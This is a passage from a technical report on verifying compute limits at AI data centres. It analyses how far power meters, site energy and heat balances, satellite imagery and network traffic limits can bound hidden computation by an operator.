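Kimpson and colleagues assume a noiseless meter and use total energy instead of the minute-by-minute power trace. If $r$ and $P_0$ can vary freely within their ranges, the shape of the trace gives no further information about how much computation took place. On real hardware, $r$ and $P_0$ can vary less freely.

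### What changes the cost of an operation

To find out how much $r$ can vary, they ran the same matrix multiplication on one A100 in 60 versions, covering every combination of five number formats, six kinds of input data and two memory arrangements. Each multiplication took about 17 billion operations, a count set exactly by the size of the matrices. They repeated each version back to back for about 1.5 seconds and divided the energy used by the number of operations. The results ranged from 0.786 pJ to 19.5 pJ per operation, a factor of 25.

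Number format accounted for most of the spread. With the other two factors held fixed, going from the format that used the least energy (8-bit integers) to the one that used the most (standard 32-bit numbers) multiplied energy use by 13.5. Input data changed energy use by a factor of 1.88, and memory arrangement by a factor of 1.04. The product of the three is 26.5, close to the factor of 25 in the raw results, so the three factors act almost independently.

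A circuit uses energy when its bits flip, so the same multiplication can use more energy with some numbers than with others. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) offers this explanation for why random inputs raise power. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews earlier measurements, including one in which an A100 drew 67% more power with random values than with fixed ones while running about 4% slower. That comes to about 74% more energy per operation, not far from the 88% in the newer experiments. The effect isn't limited to NVIDIA chips. Anthony and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X lowers its clock under sustained load as more input bits change from one instruction to the next.

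Memory arrangement mattered little because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. It would matter more in programs that do fewer operations per number fetched. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates energy use on H100s with 0.52 pJ per 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ per bit read from memory. At those values, fetching one 16-bit number takes about as much energy as 360 operations.

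Honest workloads span a much narrower range. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested how well a single fixed energy per operation predicts the energy of matrix programs on the B200. The average error was 5.9% and the largest was 25%. Their own model reduced the average to 0.7%, but it needs detailed data on activity inside the chip, which comes from counters the operator controls. They also rewrote a standard matrix multiplication to move less data, which cut its total energy by 5.5% without changing the result. An operator who improved its software this way would change the energy per operation without hiding anything, so a verifier who relied on a fixed figure would have to allow for such changes.

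### The energy cap

With $r$ uncertain, the verifier can only ask whether an honest run could have used as much energy as the meter shows. Suppose the operator declares $C_{\text{dec}}$ operations. Honest work of that size costs between $r_{\text{lo}}$ and $r_{\text{hi}}$ per operation, and the overhead energy lies between $E_{0,\text{lo}}$ and $E_{0,\text{hi}}$. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier raises the alarm only when the measured energy $E$ exceeds

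$$r_{\text{hi}}\,C_{\text{dec}}+E_{0,\text{hi}}.$$

The test looks only for high readings because hidden work can add energy but never remove it.

The energy actually used is $\bar r_{\text{dec}}C_{\text{dec}}+\bar r_{\text{hid}}C_{\text{hid}}+E_0$, where the bars denote averages over the operations in question. Setting this no higher than the alarm level and solving for the hidden operations gives

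$$C_{\text{hid}}\le\frac{(r_{\text{hi}}-\bar r_{\text{dec}})\,C_{\text{dec}}+(E_{0,\text{hi}}-E_0)}{\bar r_{\text{hid}}}.$$

A guarantee has to cover the worst case. The bound therefore assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all cost as little as the measurements allow. Let $h=C_{\text{dec}}/C_{\text{max}}$ be the declared utilisation, the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. Dividing by $C_{\text{max}}$ gives the energy cap as a fraction of capacity:

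$$\beta_{\text{energy}}(h)=h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{hid}}}+\frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hid}}\,C_{\text{max}}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{hid}}$ is now the least energy a hidden operation can use, and $\Delta E_0$ is the width of the overhead range. The cap rises with $h$ because the energy used by each declared operation is uncertain, which adds to the energy the verifier cannot account for.

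### The capacity cap

Hidden work also needs time on the chips. Declared work that uses a fraction $h$ of capacity takes up at least a fraction $h$ of the window, leaving at most $1-h$. If the hidden work's number format runs $\gamma$ times as fast as the declared one, then

$$\beta_{\text{capacity}}(h)=(1-h)\,\gamma.$$

For 8-bit hidden work and 16-bit declared work on an A100, $\gamma=624/312=2$. The cap falls as $h$ rises. It depends only on the chips' published speeds and the declaration, not on the meter.

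Both caps must hold, so β is the smaller of the two. The operator chooses $h$, so the figure a verifier can quote is the largest β over all values of $h$. That occurs where the rising line meets the falling one. Writing the energy cap as $sh+b$, with slope $s$ and intercept $b$, the lines cross at

$$h^*=\frac{\gamma-b}{s+\gamma},\qquad \beta^*=\gamma\,\frac{s+b}{s+\gamma}.$$

### How the figure of 1.16 arises

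The calculation needs four inputs.

The declared range for 16-bit work is 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. Using this range assumes that the verifier can confirm the declared number format by some other check. Without that check, the verifier would have to use the full range of 0.786 to 19.5 pJ, which is about 17 times as wide. "A power meter alone" is therefore not quite an accurate description of the case behind the headline figure, which also relies on the format check.

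For the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues took 25 power readings of the card with no declared work running, in states from cold to just after a heavy job. The readings ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 W. To allow for error in the chip's energy counter, they lowered the minimum by 5% and raised the maximum by 5%, giving a range of 59.8 to 101.0 W, which is 41.2 W wide.

The experiment estimated the minimum energy per hidden operation by holding the declared work fixed in a 10-second window, adding increasing amounts of extra work and measuring the resulting rise in energy. Dividing total energy by total operations would have included idle power, which the chip draws whether or not it does any hidden work. Energy rose almost perfectly linearly, by 0.53 pJ per 8-bit operation. The bound uses the lower confidence limit, 0.51 pJ. For 16-bit hidden work, the corresponding limit is 0.76 pJ.

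The last input is the capacity ratio of 2. The slope and intercept are then

$$s=\frac{2.19-1.10}{0.51}=2.14,\qquad b=\frac{41.2\ \text{W}}{0.51\ \text{pJ}\times312\times10^{12}/\text{s}}=0.26,$$

and the crossing is at

$$h^*=\frac{2-0.26}{2.14+2}=0.42,\qquad \beta^*=2\times\frac{2.14+0.26}{2.14+2}=1.16.$$

Adding up the power confirms the result. At 42% utilisation, a chip doing only its declared work averages 131 trillion operations per second. At 2.19 pJ per operation, plus 101 W of overhead, it draws about 390 W. A chip that also runs 361 trillion hidden operations per second draws about the same total if the declared work takes 1.10 pJ per operation (144 W), the hidden work takes 0.51 pJ per operation (184 W) and overhead is 60 W.

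How much the meter helps depends on how busy the site says it is. If a site declares no work, the meter lowers the limit on hidden computation from 2 times the site's 16-bit capacity to 0.26 times. Above 42% utilisation, the capacity cap is lower than the meter's limit, so the meter adds nothing beyond what counting the chips already shows. In practice, β stays above zero even at a busy site. The fastest 16-bit program in the A100 experiments ran at 79% of the published peak, and at $h=0.79$ the formula still allows hidden computation of 0.42 times capacity.

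### How far the bound overstates the problem

The bound assumes that three quantities reach their most favourable values at the same time, and nobody has shown that a single schedule can achieve all three. On a second A100, a test schedule that passed the verifier's energy check hid at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity. At that test's 22% utilisation, the formula allows 0.72.

The true worst case for a format-checked meter on this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even at the lower figure, the verifier could not exclude a $10^{26}$ run at the example site within one window, because that requires β below 0.41.

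Using published peak speeds also favours the operator. If the calculation instead uses the speeds the programs reached (246.9 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 307.7 trillion at 8 bits), the capacity ratio falls to 1.25 and β, now a fraction of a smaller capacity, falls to 0.91.

Newer chips have the opposite effect. Rubin's 4-bit training peak is 8.75 times its 16-bit peak. With that ratio and the A100's other values, the formula gives about 1.9. Nobody has published Rubin's energy ranges, so this is only an illustration, but it isolates the effect of adding faster low-precision formats to a chip.

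### What further restrictions achieve

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how β falls as the verifier gains more information or makes stronger assumptions. In the table, each of the first four rows keeps the conditions of the rows above it, while the last row builds only on the first. The right-hand column is β multiplied by the example site's capacity of $2.4\times10^{26}$ operations per window.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Hidden operations, example site, 90 days |
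|---|---|---|
| Meter reading and a checked number format | 1.16 | $2.8\times10^{26}$ |
| Cost of the declared work, from re-execution at a known clock | 0.34 | $8.2\times10^{25}$ |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two measured AI workloads | 0.071 | $1.7\times10^{25}$ |
| The card was never cold during the window | 0.059 | $1.4\times10^{25}$ |
| Separate case: checked format, and hidden work known to be 16-bit | 0.66 | $1.6\times10^{26}$ |

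The test schedule's 0.41 corresponds to about $1.0\times10^{26}$ operations, enough for an entire run at the law's threshold. All these conversions assume that results for one chip also hold for 100,000 chips in a building.

#### Re-execution and the clock

In re-execution, the verifier runs a sample of the declared work on trusted hardware. Because the sample uses the real data, the verifier can measure the work's energy per operation directly instead of allowing for everything between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Three further A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%, and Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 pJ. With that gap, the slope $s$ drops from 2.14 to 0.10, and β drops to 0.34. With a gap of 0.2 pJ, which they use to represent hardware from different vendors, β would be 0.54.

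The improvement requires the verifier's chips to run at the same voltage as the operator's, a condition that no verifier can currently meet. Voltage changes with the clock setting, by roughly 10% in each direction. Energy per operation depends on voltage squared, so it can vary by a factor of about $(1.1/0.9)^2\approx1.5$. Work that uses 2.19 pJ at one clock setting might use 1.46 pJ at another. With that difference of 0.73 pJ, the formula gives a β of almost exactly 1, barely better than the 1.16 the verifier had before re-executing anything.

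The verifier could read the clock speed from the card, have the site lock it by policy, or infer it from the chips' electromagnetic emissions. According to Kimpson and colleagues, none of these methods is ready for use. They give no separate value of β for observing the clock, partly because they had not measured the voltage factor. Measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest that this factor will differ between chips and operating ranges. On the B200, the voltage hardly changes at low clock speeds but climbs steeply near the highest speeds.

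#### Assumptions about the hidden work

The largest proportional drop, from 0.34 to 0.071, depends on an assumption about the energy used per hidden operation, which the verifier never observes. The 0.51 pJ figure comes from multiplying matrices of zeros, which computes nothing useful, so it makes sense to ask how much energy useful hidden work would need. Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, converted most of its arithmetic to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text. It used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation in two configurations. If the floor is set at the lower confidence limit of 2.53 pJ, each unexplained joule could power about a fifth as many hidden operations.

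Two configurations of one layer can't establish a minimum for all useful work, and the paper does not claim that they do. If some useful program used 1 pJ per operation, the formula would give about 0.18 instead of 0.071. The lowest measured energy per operation has varied so much with the test program that 2.53 pJ looks more like a typical value than a minimum.

If the hidden work is known to use 16-bit formats, its lowest-energy operation takes 0.76 pJ and the capacity ratio falls to 1, which together reduce β from 1.16 to 0.66. Adding re-execution at a known clock reduces β to 0.23. The argument for assuming 16-bit formats is that anyone secretly training a frontier model would probably use them, because 8-bit integers aren't a viable way to train one from scratch. This is reasonable for an A100 but harder to defend for newer chips, which also offer 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats.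 Anthony and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, trained most of its layers in 8-bit floating point, and NVIDIA now advertises a 4-bit speed specifically for training.

#### The overhead that remains

The step from 0.071 to 0.059 relies on a milder assumption, that a card working throughout the window cannot draw as little overhead power as one that has just been switched on. Excluding the cold readings narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 W.

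Overhead accounts for about 70% of what is left at this stage. If a trusted sensor measured it directly, only the sensor's error would remain from that source, and β would fall from 0.059 to 0.030 per window. The reduction matters for a limit that lasts several years. Over Parshall's 740 days, an operator could accumulate about $1.2\times10^{26}$ hidden operations at the higher value, slightly more than the threshold, but only about $6\times10^{25}$ at the lower one.

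### From one card to a building

These numbers are for one chip model, with one version of its driver software, in one computing cluster. The formula is general, but every input has to be measured again for each kind of hardware.

The experiments also differ from real verification in ways that probably make β too low. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's internal counter, for which NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure on this model, and took the 5% tolerance from the documentation for much older chips. A meter on the power feed would have its own error and also measure conversion losses and cooling. They could not set the clock speed on their platform, and it stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz during the main experiment. An operator who controls the clock speed could vary the energy needed for computation more widely than they measured, and could possibly do hidden work with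 less energy.

The paper gives no version of the formula for a whole site. Each chip has its own utilisation and capacity cap, and the operator decides how to distribute the declared work among chips and number formats. The paper calls it "an open question" how to make the bound precise for many chips at once.

Shared equipment is the more obvious obstacle. Cooling needs vary widely between sites, so the verifier could be unable to explain some of the draw even in a well-documented building. Suppose the verifier knows the shared loads at the example site only to within a range of 50 W per chip, a tenth of the site's total draw. Adding this to the overhead range raises the headline β modestly, from 1.16 to 1.31, but doubles the most restricted figure from 0.059 to 0.12, or about $2.9\times10^{25}$ hidden operations per window.

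## Do electricity and heat meters together account for all the energy?

The calculations for the example site took its 50 MW draw as known. A meter on the grid connection measures the whole draw only if all of the site's electricity comes from the grid. A growing number of AI data centres generate their own power, and most can store some. To account for all the energy, a verifier has to list every port (a place where energy crosses the boundary) and every store (anything inside that can hold energy for later).

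### Ports and stores

| Port or store | Form of energy | How to find the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Electrical, in either direction | Voltage × current, added up over time |
| Gas pipe or fuel delivery | Chemical | Amount of fuel × its heating value |
| Solar panels | Sunlight, which the panels turn into electricity | Electricity meter on the panels' output |
| Generator exhaust | Heat | Flow and temperature, or fuel energy minus electricity |
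| Cooling water, including hot water sold to neighbours | Heat | Flow × specific heat × temperature difference |
| Air streams | Heat | The same formula, for air |
| Evaporated water | Latent heat, the energy that turns liquid into vapour | Mass evaporated × about 2.4 million joules per kilogram |
| Battery (store) | Chemical, charged and discharged as electricity | Change in charge |
| Fuel tank (store) | Chemical | Change in level × heating value |
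| Chilled-water tank (store) | Heat | Mass × specific heat × temperature change |

The energy balance residual $R$ is what remains when the verifier adds all this up:

$$R=M_{\text{in}}-M_{\text{out}}-\Delta S,$$

where $M_{\text{in}}$ and $M_{\text{out}}$ are the metered energy in and out, in every form, and $\Delta S$ is the change in stored energy (the storage term). With perfect meters on every port and store, $R$ is zero. A port that brings in energy without a meter makes $R$ negative, and one that lets energy out without a meter makes it positive.

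The verifier can reduce the number of energy flows to meter by choosing where to draw the boundary. Suppose a gas turbine inside the boundary turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity. To supply 50 MW, it burns 125 MW of fuel, and the other 75 MW leaves mostly as hot exhaust. If the boundary instead runs around the data halls and their cooling plant, with the turbine outside, the verifier can meter the electricity in the turbine's cable instead of the fuel and exhaust.

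No arrangement of meters can prove that every energy flow is metered. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. They also suggest that the verifier could compare the metered power with the site's electrical equipment, its cooling equipment and the heat the site gives off.

### Generation inside the fence

Suppose the example site takes 20 MW from the grid and 30 MW from gas engines on its own land. The grid meter records only the first 20 MW. Over 90 days, the other 30 MW adds up to 65 GWh. At 0.51 pJ per operation, the lowest figure for an A100, that would be enough for $4.6\times10^{26}$ operations, nearly as many as the chips could perform at their 8-bit peak. The capacity cap still holds, but any limit based on the grid reading fails. If the engines produced more than the site needed and the operator sold the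 surplus to the grid, the net reading would be negative.

On-site gas generation is already common at data centres in the United States, and developers plan far more of it. The market intelligence firm Cleanview counts 4.9 GW operating at US data centres and 15.8 GW under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). S&P Global (2026) estimates that the grid supplied about 64.4 GW to US data centres, including cryptocurrency mines, in 2025. On-site gas capacity is therefore about a thirteenth of the 2025 grid supply, and would be about a third of it once the plants under construction are running.

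Growth has been fast. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Cleanview's count of operating capacity nearly doubled between June and October, and that its count of capacity under construction roughly quadrupled. In March, Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) put worldwide operating capacity at only 2 GW, but that count came from a different research group, BloombergNEF, so comparing it with Cleanview's doesn't give an exact growth rate.

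Figures for planned plants are much larger and much less reliable:

| Who counted | Planned on-site gas at US data centres |
|---|---|
| Cleanview, October 2026 | over 115 GW |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | 165 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor, mid-2026 | 189 GW |

The BloombergNEF figure comes from EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026), which cautions that the figure is not a forecast. The largest figure comes from Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). Historically, only about 30% of proposed US gas projects have started operating, and Thomas told Axios to expect 20–25% of the current ones to do so.

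Data centres generate power on site mainly for speed, since a grid connection can take as long as a decade. Solar panels matter much less than gas for now. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that renewables have played an "extremely limited" part in on-site supply because they need more land than gas and can't run on demand.

A verifier would also have to keep the list of ports up to date. BloombergNEF notes that developers intend to use many of the gas plants only until the grid connection arrives, so a site's main port may change partway through an agreement. Some developers use gas generators mounted on trucks. Public records help, because a plant's air permit usually lists its generating units, but xAI's Memphis campus has run dozens of turbines since 2024, some without permits. Satellite images can show some of what these records miss. Thomas includes one of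 a recently opened plant that is among the largest of its kind and had received almost no media attention.

Once the verifier knows about a generator, metering it is easy. A meter on its output cable measures the electricity directly, and a meter on its gas pipe gives an upper limit on the electricity, because no generator can deliver more energy than its fuel contains.

### Batteries and fuel tanks

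A battery lets a site draw energy from the grid at one time and use it at another. Suppose the example site has a 100 MWh battery, enough to run everything for two hours. The grid meter could read zero for those two hours while the chips worked at full load. Later the battery has to recharge, and that energy passes through the meter.

Over a long window the shift hardly matters. The battery can contribute at most one full charge net, if it starts the window full and ends it empty. That is 100 MWh, or 0.09% of the 108 GWh the site uses in 90 days. Cycling the battery more often doesn't raise this limit, because the meter records every recharge.

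The battery's losses are larger. If a tenth of the energy put into it turns to heat, delivering 100 MWh a day for 90 days wastes about 1 GWh, which is 0.9% of the site's consumption and ten times the battery's capacity. This energy passes through the grid meter but never reaches a chip. A verifier who sees only the grid reading can't tell it from energy used for computation, so the battery needs its own meter for both charging and discharging.

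There is much less public data on batteries at AI sites than on gas plants. CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026) reports that Google is developing a campus near Haskell, Texas, with on-site battery storage. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that on-site power plants as a whole could meet a quarter to a third of the growth in data centres' electricity demand through 2030.

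Fuel for the backup generators usually stores more energy than a battery. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of AI data centres notes that operators often install enough backup generators to carry a site's full load, though less often at the largest AI sites. Diesel holds about 10 kWh per litre, and a generator might turn 40% of that into electricity. At that efficiency, the example site would need 12,500 litres an hour. A tank that lasts two days could supply 2.4 GWh, or about 2% of the site's consumption over the window. Running the site on diesel for longer would require deliveries of about 300,000 litres a day, which inspectors could hardly miss.

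Some sites also store cold, for example by chilling a tank of water at night and drawing on it during the day. This moves the chiller's electricity use and the release of heat to different hours, so a verifier comparing the two over a short period also has to track the tank's temperature. *Waste-to-Energy-Coupled AI Data Centers*, which is mainly about another source of cooling, cites studies in which reservoir-sized cold stores displaced large amounts of electricity.

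### Heat as a check for missing electricity

Nearly all the electricity a site uses becomes heat, which has to be removed or the chips will overheat. A site that uses 50 MW must therefore remove about 50 MW of heat, wherever the electricity came from. This means a heat meter can reveal electricity that bypassed the electricity meters.

For a stream of water, the heat carried away per second is

$$H=\dot m\,c\,\Delta T,$$

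where $\dot m$ is the mass of water flowing per second, $c$ is the specific heat (about 4,186 joules to warm a kilogram of water by one degree), and $\Delta T$ is the rise in temperature. For 50 MW and a rise of 10 degrees,

$$\dot m=\frac{50\times10^6}{4186\times10}\approx1{,}200\ \text{kg/s},$$

or a little over a cubic metre of water every second. With a rise of 20 degrees, half the flow would do.

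If the site whose grid meter reads 20 MW had no other electricity, it would need only about 480 kg of water per second at the same temperature rise. If the heat meter measures 1,200 kg per second, the residual is −30 MW, which equals the output of the unmetered engines. The verifier can detect this discrepancy without knowing that the engines exist. The smallest discrepancy the check could reveal depends on the accuracy of the meters.

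The check works only if the heat meters cover every exit. If 30 MW came in through an unmetered cable and 30 MW of heat left through an unmetered pipe, the residual would be zero, as it was when the source and sink cancelled in the earlier room example. Heat is much easier to meter completely when it leaves in water than in air. Air holds about a quarter as much heat per kilogram as water and is far less dense, so removing 50 MW with a 10-degree rise takes over 4,000 cubic metres of air per second, spread over many vents. Liquid cooling brings most of the heat into a few pipes. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) describes how the heat density of new chips is making liquid cooling mainstream.

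Heat can also come in from outside. An absorption chiller cools using heat instead of a compressor, and *Waste-to-Energy-Coupled AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes running such chillers on heat from plants that burn household waste. The heat that drives the chillers then leaves the site together with the heat from the chips. A verifier who did not meter this heat as it entered would measure more heat leaving than electricity entering, and would suspect an honest operator of hiding a generator.

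### Chillers and evaporation

Most of the practical difficulty lies between the racks and the outside air. A chiller is a refrigerator for water. It takes heat $Q$ from the water that cools the racks and passes it to a second loop, which carries it outdoors. The compressor needs electricity $W_{\text{c}}$ to do this, and that also becomes heat, so the outdoor loop carries

$$H_{\text{outdoor}}=Q+W_{\text{c}}.$$

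Suppose the example site's data halls use 42 MW, the compressors 7 MW, and the pumps and fans of the cooling plant 1 MW. A meter on the indoor loop reads about 42 MW and one on the outdoor loop about 49 MW. Both readings are correct, but if the verifier compared the indoor one with the site's total of 50 MW, 8 MW would seem to be missing. The verifier has to match each heat reading with the electricity used on the same side of the meter, which requires separate electricity readings for the cooling plant. *Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors* (2026) models a chiller unit's electricity use as the sum of the electricity used by the compressor, a pump for each of the two loops, and the fan of the cooling tower. The total changes over time with the number of units running.

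Cooling towers lose much of their heat by evaporating water. At 30 °C, evaporating one kilogram takes about 2.43 million joules, so evaporating 21 kg per second, less than a fiftieth of the circulating flow in the earlier example, would remove all 50 MW. A verifier who metered only the temperature of the air leaving the tower would miss most of the heat.

A data centre's water use is only loosely related to the heat it gives off, so the water bill is a poor substitute for a heat meter. Zhang and colleagues modelled liquid-cooled sites with evaporative towers in 57 cities and found that the sites use between 0.38 and 2.63 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, depending on the climate and the coolant temperature. For 42 MW of computing equipment over 90 days, that is 34 to 240 million litres. Water use also depends on the operator's settings: in the model, raising the threshold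 for spraying water from an outdoor temperature of 1 °C to 20 °C cut median water use by 70%.

Not all the water evaporates, either. Cooling towers drain some of it to keep minerals from building up, and in the model, the drained water equals an eighth of the evaporated amount. Even a perfect measurement of evaporation can overstate the site's heat, because in hot, dry weather the incoming air also gives up heat to evaporate the water. A verifier who calculated heat from the evaporated water could then get a figure higher than all the heat the site rejected.

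The simplest solution is to measure the heat before it reaches the tower. In a closed-circuit tower, the kind Zhang and colleagues modelled, the fluid carrying the heat stays inside coils while water runs over them. The fluid's flow rate and its temperatures entering and leaving the coils are enough to calculate the rejected heat, without knowing how much water evaporated. The tower then lies outside the boundary, and its fans and spray pumps need a separate electricity meter.

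Newer sites may avoid much of this trouble. If the water entering the racks can be as warm as 49 °C, dry coolers (essentially large radiators) can cool the racks without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year in every climate zone in the study. At 45 °C, the highest temperature NVIDIA has indicated for its Rubin systems, they can do so across 77% of the world's land area. Such a site has no compressor heat to subtract for most of the year and evaporates no water.

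### Chips, other loads and operations

Heat readings do not show how much of the energy went to the chips and how much to pumps, fans and power supplies. Engineers describe the split with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Epoch AI cites an average of 1.09 for Google's data centres in 2025 and a survey average of 1.44 for sites of at least 30 MW. The example site gives off 50 MW of heat in either case, but its computing equipment would use 46 MW at a PUE of 1.09 and 35 MW at 1.44.

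This ambiguity is smaller at efficient sites because less energy goes to anything other than computing equipment. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best current liquid-cooled designs could reach a PUE of 1.07 to 1.08, which would leave only 3 to 4 MW for everything else.

Even the computing equipment's share of the energy varies for reasons unrelated to computation. Warmer chips leak more current. Zhang and colleagues derive an increase in server power of about 0.28% per degree Celsius of coolant temperature, from measurements on a liquid-cooled server that was training a model. At that rate, raising the coolant from 20 to 45 °C would add about 7% to the servers' draw with no extra computation. The electricity meter and the heat meter would both register the same increase.

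When the two meters agree, the verifier has good evidence that no large supply of electricity went unmetered. Their agreement doesn't make the number of operations any less uncertain, because β already assumes a perfect energy reading. The honest and cheating jobs that Kimpson and colleagues matched in total energy would also give off the same total heat.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues were more hopeful in the earlier *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They expected that a reasonably accurate measurement of a site's energy could be converted into a reasonable approximation of its operations, though they thought such coarse readings might reveal only large violations. They pointed to economists who have used energy data to question China's reported growth. The comparison is fair for honest sites, but the A100 experiments show that the conversion is much too imprecise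 when an operator chooses the workload with the meter in mind.

### Estimates from a distance

An outside party can learn something about a site's heat without visiting it. Wasil and colleagues considered infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because the heat from so many chips is hard to mask. Commercial infrared images have since become much easier to get. UP42's *SatVu*, a catalogue page for one company's thermal satellites, offers daily images at 3.5-metre resolution from 2026 onwards and uses a data centre in Abilene, Texas, as its sample.

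These images show where a site is hot, not how much power it uses. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The mine that the article identifies as the likely subject uses 700 MW, but that figure did not come from the image.

Converting a thermal image into a power figure is hard because a thermal camera barely registers heat carried away by moving air and water vapour. A surface at 40 °C radiates roughly 100 watts more per square metre than one at 25 °C. If the example site had 10,000 square metres of such warm surface, it would radiate about 1 MW extra, and the other 49 MW would leave in the air and vapour. An analyst would need to model the fans, the wind and the cooling equipment to estimate the total, and no one seems to have published an error range for such estimates at AI sites.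 Thermal images are more useful for simpler questions. Epoch AI sometimes uses ones taken by drones to tell whether a data centre has started operating and what kind of cooling and power equipment it has.

Counting the cooling equipment has produced much better estimates. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooler in satellite images, counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans' diameter. It then estimates cooling capacity using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Dividing that capacity by a factor that allows for heat from power supplies and lighting gives the power of the computing equipment, and multiplying the result by the PUE at peak load gives the power of the whole site.

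For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate of capacity closely matches one based on water flow. The building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which the model calculates a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW by the industry's usual rule.

The typical error is larger. The true cooling capacity could in principle be twice or half the estimate, because the same cooler removes more or less heat depending on the temperatures at which it runs. The estimates so far have been between 77% and 118% of reference values from other sources, such as the number of chips on site. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those reference values, so its errors on new sites are probably larger. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

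If an estimate of 50 MW is uncertain by a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be anywhere from 36 to 70 MW. That would cast serious doubt on a claim that the site runs on 20 MW, but the estimate could not detect an extra 5 MW. The count also measures how much heat the equipment could remove, not how much it is removing, so a site with half its racks empty has the same number of fans as a full one.

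Combining several kinds of evidence narrows the range of power estimates only somewhat. Epoch AI has six estimates for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, some from reported figures and others from its models of cooling equipment and chips. They run from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model can't cover Amazon's standard data centre because it has no obvious fans outside, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

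## What can metering the network show about computation inside?

A network meter counts the bits that cross the boundary on each cable. A verifier can check the electricity and heat meters against each other, because energy is conserved, but can't check network traffic this way, because computers create and delete data all the time.

### Data does not balance

Let $Q$ be the number of bits stored inside the boundary, and let $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ be the bits per second that enter and leave. Then

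$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=R_{\text{in}}-R_{\text{out}}+G,$$

where $G$ is the rate at which the machines inside write new data, minus the rate at which they delete it. Its value depends on whatever software the operator runs. If a site downloads a one-terabyte model and copies it to 100 servers, it holds 100 TB after an inflow of 1 TB. It can then delete every copy, and nothing leaves. A verifier therefore can't work out from the traffic how much data the site holds, let alone how many operations it has performed.

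Training also does a lot of arithmetic on each byte. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses the standard estimate that training takes six operations per token for each of the model's parameters (its numerical weights). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so each token takes about 2.4 trillion operations. A run of $10^{26}$ operations on a model of this size would need about 41 trillion tokens, or 87 TB of text at the 17 bits per token that Scher and Thiergart allow. A 1 Gb/s link could deliver that in eight days, and the chips could then train for months without a network connection.

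The site might import even less data. According to Rahman, no one has yet assembled tens of trillions of distinct tokens from the open web, so a developer might train on the same text several times. Models at the site can also generate training text. Low traffic is therefore compatible with any amount of computation.

### What a traffic limit does bound

Every link has a maximum speed, which gives the verifier an inequality that holds for any kind of data. Carrying $S$ bytes over a link of $R$ bits per second takes at least $8S/R$ seconds. For a one-terabyte model and a 1 Gb/s link, that is

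$$\frac{8\times10^{12}}{10^{9}}=8{,}000\ \text{s}\approx2.2\ \text{hours}.$$

| What crosses the boundary | Size | At 1 Gb/s | At 100 Mb/s | At 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-terabyte model | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16 bits per parameter | 810 GB | 1.8 hours | 18 hours | 75 days |
| The same model at 1 bit per parameter | 51 GB | 7 minutes | 1.1 hours | 4.7 days |
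| Text for a $10^{26}$ run | 87 TB | 8 days | 81 days | 22 years |

The third row is there because a model's size is not fixed. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief willing to retrain a stolen model could compress it to about one bit per parameter. A verifier who wants to keep a model inside a building should therefore assume the smaller size.

These times are long only if the limit is far below what a site's cables can carry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives 100 Gb/s as a typical speed for one link at a data centre's edge, and sending a terabyte at that speed takes 80 seconds. A site that serves text to customers could manage with much less bandwidth. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s writing text with Llama 3.1 405B would send about 0.1 Gb/s in total. A terabyte could still leave in less than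 a day if the limit were set at that rate.

Limiting network traffic at the data centre's boundary can also slow a training run that spans several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates. It has no effect on a run within one building.

### Slow links between groups of chips

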